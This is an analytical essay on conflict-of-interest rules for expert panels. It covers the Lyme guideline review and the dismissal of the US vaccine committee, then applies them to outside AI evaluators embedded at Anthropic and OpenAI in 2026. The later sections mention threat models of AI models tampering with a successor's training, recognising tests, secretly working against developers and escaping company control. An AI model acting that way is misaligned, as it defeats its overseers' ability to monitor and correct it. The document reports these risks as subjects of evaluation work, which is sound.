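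These interests could have biased the panel in different directions, so the list of ties alone can't show which way it leaned. A panelist who advised an insurer had a reason to oppose long, expensive treatment, as the guideline did. One with a stake in a diagnostic test had a reason to insist on testing. One with a tie to a company that sold antibiotics would, if anything, have had a reason to favor longer courses.

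The two sides had settled the day before the announcement. American Medical News' *Lyme treatment accord ends antitrust probe* (2008) reported that the society would convene a new, independent panel to decide whether the guideline needed revision. An ombudsman would oversee the process, and the guideline would stay in effect in the meantime. IDSA (2008) called the review a voluntary step "to clear the air". It pointed out that Blumenthal had filed no complaint, no court had made any findings, and the society had paid no fine and accepted no limits on its future guidelines.

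The ombudsman vetted the new panel's members for conflicts of interest, according to the journal version of the *Final report of the Lyme disease review panel* (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010). The panel had nine scientists and physicians, none of whom had served on an earlier Lyme guideline panel, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Panel Upholds Lyme Disease Treatment Guidelines*. They worked for more than a year, met 16 times, held an all-day public hearing and received evidence from more than 150 people and organisations. In April 2010 they unanimously concluded that the guideline needed no changes, as HealthDay's *Scientific Panel Upholds Lyme Disease Treatment Guidelines* reported. They found the recommendations "medically and scientifically justified", as quoted in Healio's *Independent panel upholds Lyme disease guidelines* (2010).

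### What the second panel's verdict proved

The society's supporters considered the matter settled, because people with no part in the original guideline had examined the same questions in public and agreed with it. The panel's chair, Carol Baker, called this "truly an extraordinary review process".

Blumenthal was less satisfied, although he had earlier praised the review's public hearing as a model of transparency and fairness in *Attorney General Says Today's IDSA Hearing Should Set Standard* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2009). By the following February, when he was running for the US Senate, he had written to the society that it did not appear to be honoring the settlement, according to *Blumenthal says group not complying with Lyme disease agreement* (Borsuk, 2010). When the panel reported, he repeated in *Attorney General Statement On IDSA Guidelines Review Panel Report*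 (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010) that he had uncovered "credible evidence of undisclosed conflicts of interest", and he promised to assess whether the society had met its obligations.

Patient groups disputed that the panel had really upheld the guideline. In *Lyme Disease review panel*, the British charity Lyme Disease Action found significant shifts of emphasis in the full report, notably on whether a diagnosis requires a positive blood test. The panel had put off its suggested changes until the next update without giving a reason. The charity also complained in *Lyme disease: hiding behind the panel* that headlines about the unanimous verdict hid disagreements recorded in the report, and that Britain's Department of Health was using those headlines to defend its own advice. Johnson and Stricker (2010) titled their reply to the report "A Pyrrhic Victory?"

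Most of these positions are compatible. Blumenthal could be right about the undisclosed interests and the new panel right about the antibiotics. A little probability shows how much each fact should change a reader's mind. Suppose someone begins by thinking that a guideline is as likely to be sound as unsound. If a panel would endorse a sound guideline with probability *a* and an unsound one with probability *b*, then after it endorses the guideline

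$$P(\text{sound})=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a panel is so conflicted that it would write the same advice whatever the evidence, *a* equals *b* and the probability that the advice is sound stays at 50%. Learning about the conflicts therefore removes a reason to believe the advice, but doesn't give a reason to believe the opposite. If a screened panel would uphold 90% of sound guidelines and 30% of unsound ones, its endorsement raises the probability to 75%. If its members came from the same circle as the first panel and would instead uphold 70% of unsound guidelines, the probability rises only to 56%. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument over the second panel's independence mattered. The society had convened that panel itself, although an ombudsman had checked its members.

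The result does not excuse the original process either. In its 2011 report, the Institute of Medicine used the case as a prominent example of why guideline developers need a sound process. A panel that discloses its members' interests and answers its opponents' evidence can avoid spending more than a year defending conclusions that were right.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on the use of vaccines since 1964. It makes recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and insurers must by law cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient. On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who runs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), removed all 17 members (HHS, 2025).

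In *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, Kennedy (2025) gave avoiding conflicts of interest as the main reason for the change. ACSH's *Radical Transparency or Spin?* quotes his argument at length. A House investigation in 2000 had found that enforcement of the committee's conflict rules was "weak to nonexistent", and Kennedy wrote that the problem persisted because most members had received substantial funding from drug companies. Fox News reported that he also promised the committee would stop being "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas".

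The other reason Kennedy gave was that, without the removals, the administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028, according to Mitchell (2025), in *RFK Jr. Removes All 17 Members of Vaccine Advisory Committee*. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. An elected government may reasonably want advisers it has chosen, but this reason would have applied equally to a committee with no ties to industry.

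Critics objected to both the reasons for the firings and their scale. The head of the American Public Health Association called them a "coup", and the president of the American Medical Association warned that they could speed the return of preventable diseases, according to epocrates' *RFK Jr. abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel*. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that Kennedy's statement did not detail any conflicts among the members he removed.

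### How common the conflicts were

In August 2025, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie published *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, which examined the 99 meetings at which ACIP voted between 2000 and 2024. The share of members who had reported a financial conflict in the CDC's database fell from 42.8% to 5.0% over the period.

| Members attending who reported | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
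|---|---|---|---|
| Any financial conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research funding | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Kennedy was right that conflicts had once been common. But at his confirmation hearing he said that 97% of the committee's members had them, a figure he took from the House report of 2000, which concerned a single vaccine. With about 14 voting members at a meeting, the rate for 2016 to 2024 amounts to less than one conflicted member per meeting on average. Only one of the 17 members Kennedy removed had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She had run vaccine trials and recused herself from discussions and decisions on the vaccines involved.

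Enforcement is harder to judge. On average, only 2.1% of members recused themselves at meetings from 2016 onwards, about a third of the percentage with a reported conflict. Some members may have stayed when they should have recused themselves. But the database also includes past ties, and members had to recuse themselves only over a current tie to a product under discussion, so the two rates should differ even if everyone followed the rules.

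The figures also depend on what members chose to report, and payment records have shown that guideline authors often fail to report payments. Kennedy's claim that most members had received industry money could be true even though almost none had reported a conflict. HHS staff could have looked up the doctors among the 17 in the department's own Open Payments database within a day. A published list of payments would have been far better evidence than a 25-year-old investigation of different people.

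### Choosing the replacements

Kennedy announced the first new members two days after the dismissals. He said he would not appoint anyone who worked directly for the vaccine industry, according to RISE Health's *RFK Jr. announces new members of vaccine advisory panel*. Based on their disclosures, the dismissed members would apparently have met this condition too, so it can't explain why all of them were dismissed. Pharmacy Times' *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members* quotes him as saying the new members were committed to "gold-standard science" and to demanding definitive safety data.

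Details of the selection emerged in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), a ruling by a federal judge in Massachusetts, compares the selection with the usual procedure. Choosing members had historically taken about two years. The committee's staff invited nominations widely, candidates submitted references and conflict forms, and a steering committee reviewed them in depth. In 2025 the process took less than four months even by the most generous estimate, with limited outreach and no public notice asking for nominations.

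Murphy found that at most six of the committee's 15 members in March 2026 appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management. The government answered that every member had an advanced degree and that together they covered a wide range of clinical and research work. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but the committee's charter asks for expertise in vaccines or immunisation.

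Kennedy also described organisations as having conflicts of interest. He removed medical societies' representatives from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, and called the societies "special interest groups". Doctors do have interests in vaccine policy, and some earn money from giving vaccines. But the representatives could also have told the committee when it had missed a study.

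### A vote without the usual framework

ACIP had for years used GRADE or the Evidence to Recommendations framework, which serves the same purpose as GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework. The framework doesn't always lead to a recommendation to vaccinate. For example, the committee considered extending the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers, to adults aged 27 to 45. According to a declaration cited in Murphy's ruling, the framework showed that the benefit varied between individuals and that a routine recommendation would be expensive, so the committee left the decision to patients and their doctors.

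In December 2025 the new committee made a similar change for hepatitis B, which can cause lifelong liver disease. The CDC had recommended a dose for every newborn since 1991. The committee voted 8 to 3 that parents should make an individual decision if the mother has tested negative. The data presented on the birth dose included no meta-analysis or formal framework for evaluating evidence, according to Avalere Health's *December 2025 ACIP Insights and 2026 Emerging Priorities*. CIDRAP's *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation* reported that an improvised two-minute speaking limit cut some members off.

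Officials saw the meeting differently. CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) notes that members had heard presentations on disease burden and vaccine safety the day before. In CDC's *December 2025 ACIP Meeting Summary*, vice chair Robert Malone stresses scientific rigor and the need to explain the committee's reasons to the public. Jim O'Neill, then CDC's acting director, praised a "well-informed, rigorous discussion", according to ConsultantLive's *CDC Changes Infant Hepatitis B Vaccine Recommendation*.

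Presentations are a poor substitute for a systematic review because the speakers choose which studies to show. The most telling objection came from Joseph Hibbeln, one of Kennedy's own appointees. Manatt's *ACIP Votes to End Universal Hepatitis B Birth Dose Recommendation* reports that he called the vote "unconscionable" because the committee had put off the question for three months to gather data and had then seen no evidence that delaying the first dose was safe or effective. Hibbeln is a psychiatrist, and Murphy later listed him among the members with no evident vaccine expertise, but he could still notice that the evidence was missing.

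None of this proves the new advice was wrong. Several countries don't vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B, and a careful panel might have found good reasons to join them. But this committee left no record that would let readers check its reasons.

### The case in court

In a ruling on 16 March 2026, Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. He also suspended a January memo in which O'Neill had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee.

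Murphy's ruling contains very little about conflicts of interest. He relied mainly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for its work. He found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that this committee's membership was not, given the members' backgrounds and the unexplained departure from the usual procedure. He didn't decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the committee. He also didn't reinstate the 17 dismissed members, and left HHS to assemble a lawful committee.

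The ruling is also preliminary. Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show some members had more relevant experience, and he called it a close question whether the groups faced irreparable harm that would justify acting before a trial. The groups suing the official over his panel also have interests of their own. Their doctors had to do extra unpaid work because of the changes, and two of the groups write guidelines. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs' Response Brief* (2026) lists among the groups the Infectious Diseases Society of America, which once had to defend its own panel against an elected official.

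The administration appealed in April, but only against the suspension of the 13 appointments. Its lawyers argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". In *Defendants' Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), they also argued that the groups lack standing to challenge the appointments and that an appointment is not the kind of final decision a court can review.

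At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges seemed doubtful about how Murphy had written his order. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the block was an important protection for public health. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

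By the time of the hearing, ACIP had not met since Murphy's ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, and without enough members it couldn't issue recommendations on flu shots or anything else. The administration blames the judge, while the medical groups blame the way Kennedy chose the members, who had replaced a committee with one reported conflict.

### Making a conflict rule hard to misuse

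Both officials said they were protecting the public from biased experts, but one got a panel's work checked and the other got a new panel. A conflict rule can be used for either purpose, and a small example shows how easily it can change a decision.

Suppose a committee of 17 favors a vaccine by 10 to 7. Five of the ten supporters and three of the seven opponents have ties to a company. If an official removes everyone with a tie, the vaccine still wins 5 to 4. If the official removes only the supporters with ties, it loses 5 to 7. Every person removed had a real conflict, so each removal looks justified on its own. To detect the misuse, someone has to compare the members who were removed with those who were allowed to stay.

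A broad definition of a conflict gives an official more members to choose from when deciding whom to remove. A threshold fixed in advance, such as payments above a stated sum in the past three years, limits that choice, particularly if the person who set it didn't know whom it would affect. Applying the threshold equally to all members prevents the selective removal in the example. An independent decision-maker has less to gain from the outcome, and published reasons let outsiders check whether the other three conditions were met.

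| Safeguard | Lyme review | Dismissal of the vaccine committee |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | Vetting for conflicts, and nobody from earlier Lyme panels | Members already had to recuse themselves over current ties; Kennedy replaced them all instead |
| Equal application | The ombudsman vetted the whole new panel | All 17 lost their seats, though only one had reported a tie |
| Independent decision-maker | An ombudsman from outside the society | The secretary, who also chose the successors |
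| Published reasons | A public hearing and a report with more than 1,000 citations | An article and a press release that did not list members' conflicts |

The Lyme review rates much better, but Blumenthal's original accusation would not have rated as well. He was an elected official who investigated the society, negotiated the remedy and then announced the society's faults in a press release. His advantage over Kennedy was that he didn't choose the new panel and couldn't dictate its conclusions.

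Removing everyone at once avoids singling anyone out, but it treats a member who recused herself properly, and 16 who reported nothing, the same as someone who had taken money and hidden it. It also gives the official control of every seat. A better test of equal treatment is whether the replacements have to meet a standard that the people they replaced failed.

A government could set a fair threshold for conflicts, apply it to everyone and still appoint 17 people without conflicts who know little about vaccines, which is close to what Murphy objected to. A conflict rule therefore needs a separate requirement for expertise.

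### Disputes over who may judge AI safety

So many AI evaluators have some tie to a developer that a rule excluding anyone with "ties to industry" would be easy to misuse against them. Officials who already consider the evaluators too close to the top companies could use it to remove almost any evaluator whose findings they disliked, and so could a developer that had the right to object to its assessors.

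METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust an assessment materially less. It can help an organisation examine itself, but it would make a poor exclusion rule because it sets no threshold and an opponent could always claim to be the reasonable outsider. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for the developer in the past 12 months would be cruder but harder to manipulate. The rule would also have to apply to the defense contractors and rival developers that some people have suggested as alternatives.

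The European Commission's plan to score evaluators comes closest to including the four safeguards, since the Commission would publish its criteria and a public office would apply them to every evaluator. Its weak point is that the office deciding the scores also pays METR for advice. The office could address this by having someone else score METR and publishing the reasons for each score.

Any such rule also has to cover what happens while a challenge is under way. The Lyme guideline stayed in effect during its review, whereas the vaccine committee stopped working. If a regulator disqualified an AI evaluator halfway through an assessment, the developer might release the model with no outside verdict, which would benefit a developer that expected a bad one. The rule should specify who takes over the work and whether the developer has to wait for the result.

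## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Even an evaluator with no ties to a developer can judge only what the developer lets it see. Until recently, that was usually a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

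Apollo earns money from evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but the three points are sound regardless. Both Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September. By early December 2026, only METR's work at Anthropic appears to have produced a published report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR had complained that Anthropic considered only whether AI could automate research completely. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

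Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They examined Anthropic's records and held about 15 interviews with its employees. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says the records included performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model.

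Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks.

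| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

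METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate has doubled and the guess is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. One researcher told METR that AI had made it practical to try far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

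### The disagreement over Anthropic's August report

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) noted that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products and systems by then.

The private version of the same report, which METR read, was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the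 level of acceleration", according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

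That same week, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

An estimate just under two supports the words "not yet by a factor of 2", but someone who read only the public version wouldn't have learned that Anthropic thought it might be over the threshold. Lundh and colleagues found a similar problem in sponsored drug studies, whose conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of unsponsored studies.

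### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. It could also freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

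Cotra reports that the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

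Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The reason is believable, since a rival would want to know how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress, and people who worry about an AI race have grounds to keep that secret. But the same reason could justify removing almost any fact about how a company trains its models, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applied it narrowly. Anthropic was also preparing what might be the largest share sale in history. It isn't obvious which finding would have suited the company, because rapid progress attracts both investors and regulators.

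Redactions mattered much less in an earlier METR project. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control, and reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The speed of a company's research is much closer to its trade secrets than that risk is. Evidence can also stay private without any redaction. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic requested no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

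Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, but Anthropic can still require some redactions. The company can't veto METR's reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) made this its headline, saying that Anthropic wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. But the November report showed that an evaluator can be free to announce a verdict without being free to give the reasons for it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

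The job talks and friendships that METR has disclosed don't show that it went easy on Anthropic, and its criticism of the August report suggests it didn't. But readers can't see most of the evidence and have to trust the evaluators, so these ties matter more than they would if the data were public.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In the agreements it announced on 16 November, OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different subject.

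| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
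| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavorable. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

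Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were incomplete and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, readers might learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

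Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. It takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

The strictest of these terms bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models were central to METR's finding at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made it harder to dismiss the change as a single jump. Under Transluce's terms, this result would have reached the board committee but not the public.

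Goodfire's role differs from the others because its main audience is the company it assesses. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a company that might receive another offer of that size has more at stake than one hoping to be rehired.

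Critics focused on the gap between these terms and the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial, which could easily discourage a worried engineer from getting in touch.

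OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims. The point about standards is weak because the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions in September, and Altman had set a standard himself when he compared the access to an employee's. But Mowshowitz is right that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that it chose credible assessors. Apollo, which had argued for employee-equivalent access seven weeks earlier, called its agreement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation.

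### How a guideline panel would read METR's report

A panel using GRADE would first separate three of METR's claims: that Anthropic's progress has sped up, that AI caused most of the change, and that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the first claim.

| GRADE question | What an outsider can see | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
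| Risk of bias | Anthropic supplied the scores for unreleased models | Whether it tested every model in the same way |
| Inconsistency | The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 with all developers' models | Whether the private data favor one explanation |
| Indirectness | The index covers tasks that are easy to grade | Whether private evidence shows gains in open-ended work |
| Imprecision | The interval and the range under other assumptions | Very little |
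| Missing evidence | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | How strong it was and whether any of it pointed the other way |

Whether a panel would rate down for imprecision depends on the threshold, as it did for steroids and pneumonia. A panel that asked only whether progress had sped up wouldn't rate down, because the whole interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is above 1. If it asked whether the pace of progress had doubled, it would, because the interval extends well below 2. The interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR found that most of the other assumptions it tried, which gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well.

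METR's comparison also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which measures current progress against the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's comparison period included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, which could make the later increase look larger. The evidence seems to support moderate certainty that progress has sped up, but only low certainty that it has doubled.

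The claim about AI's share is much harder for outsiders to rate. It is a before-and-after comparison within one company, with hiring and other changes at the same time, so it would start at low certainty. Anthropic removed from the public report the evidence that might have raised that rating. A panel restricted to the public report would probably rate the claim's certainty very low, while METR, which saw the removed evidence, could reasonably rate it higher.

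Cotra offers a partial check that needs no secrets. A model's capabilities grow through better methods, at rate *g*ₘ, and through more training compute, at rate *g*꜀. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, better methods have to arrive faster by a factor of

$$s=\frac{2(g_m+g_c)-g_c}{g_m}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_m}$$

If compute contributed at least half as much as better methods, but no more than they did, *s* is between 2.5 and 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, labour has to become *s*² times as productive. Cotra allows for *s* between 2 and 3, which gives 4 to 9 times, and settles on about 10 because good ideas get harder to find. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

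The two figures agree surprisingly well, but the check is weak. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also so sensitive to its assumptions that many different poll results would have seemed to confirm it. With *s* at 2.5, labour has to become 6.3 times as productive if it has the same weight as computing power, 3.7 times if its weight is 70%, and 21 times if its weight is 30%.

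Outsiders can check almost nothing about the claim of low risk. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, which is reassuring, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. "Low" also has no number attached, so two readers could accept the claim while taking it to mean very different levels of risk.

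Low certainty may be enough for some decisions. Anthropic's threshold covers even progress that the company only expects, and it requires only that AI *plausibly* explains that progress. This resembles GRADE's exception for possible catastrophic harm, under which a panel can act before the evidence is strong. A developer would defeat the purpose of an early-warning threshold if it waited for high certainty before admitting it had crossed it.

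### Two arrangements, both voluntary

Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish a finding that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. But METR agreed with the company that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what a developer would do if an embedded evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

Two cases can establish little about developers in general. Even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ever interferes improperly with an assessment, the formula for clean test results gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%, on how often developers in general would do so. This bound assumes that the two companies are a random sample, but both volunteered, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

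The Anthropic case isn't a full test of employee-like access either, because most of METR's work took place before the company announced that access. OpenAI's programme has barely started. Transluce's six weeks will run into January, and Apollo's four months will probably end in the spring.

### Partial remedies for missing evidence

One remedy is to give a second evaluator the same access and have it reach its own conclusion before it sees the first one's. METR's team disagreed among themselves about the acceleration, so another team might well read the evidence differently. If each evaluator has a probability *m* of missing a serious flaw, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both miss it is

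$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

If *m* is 30%, two independent evaluators would both miss the flaw 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss it about 20% of the time. Evaluators who share funders, friends and methods could easily be that correlated, and any two who see only the documents a developer selects lack the same information. OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this check, because each examines something different. A developer would also object that every extra evaluator is another possible source of leaks.

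A redaction log would reveal less. METR's table of missing evidence is a good start. A full log would list each removal, the developer's reason for it and the conclusion it affects. It should also record whether the missing item supports that conclusion or counts against it. Readers need this information most, and it often reveals nothing about how a model works. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refuses, which would cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. Redactions could also expire, since details of how a company trained a model are worth much less to rivals two years later.

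Someone outside the developer could also read the full report. The board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The European Commission can already demand access to models under the AI Act, but it would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The public would therefore have to trust the Commission's reading without seeing the evidence.

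Registering claims in advance would address a different weakness. Before seeing the data, METR could have named the models it would include, the date when it expected the faster period to begin and its assumption about task difficulty. It could still have reported the other analyses, but readers would know that it hadn't picked 1.9 from a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic could likewise have stated which indicator, at what value, would count as crossing its threshold, so that in August there would have been an agreed way to interpret an estimate of 1.97.

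This works only for claims that someone can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A developer could already register a forecast for a capability index, but specifying in advance what would prove that the risk of a catastrophe is low would be much harder.
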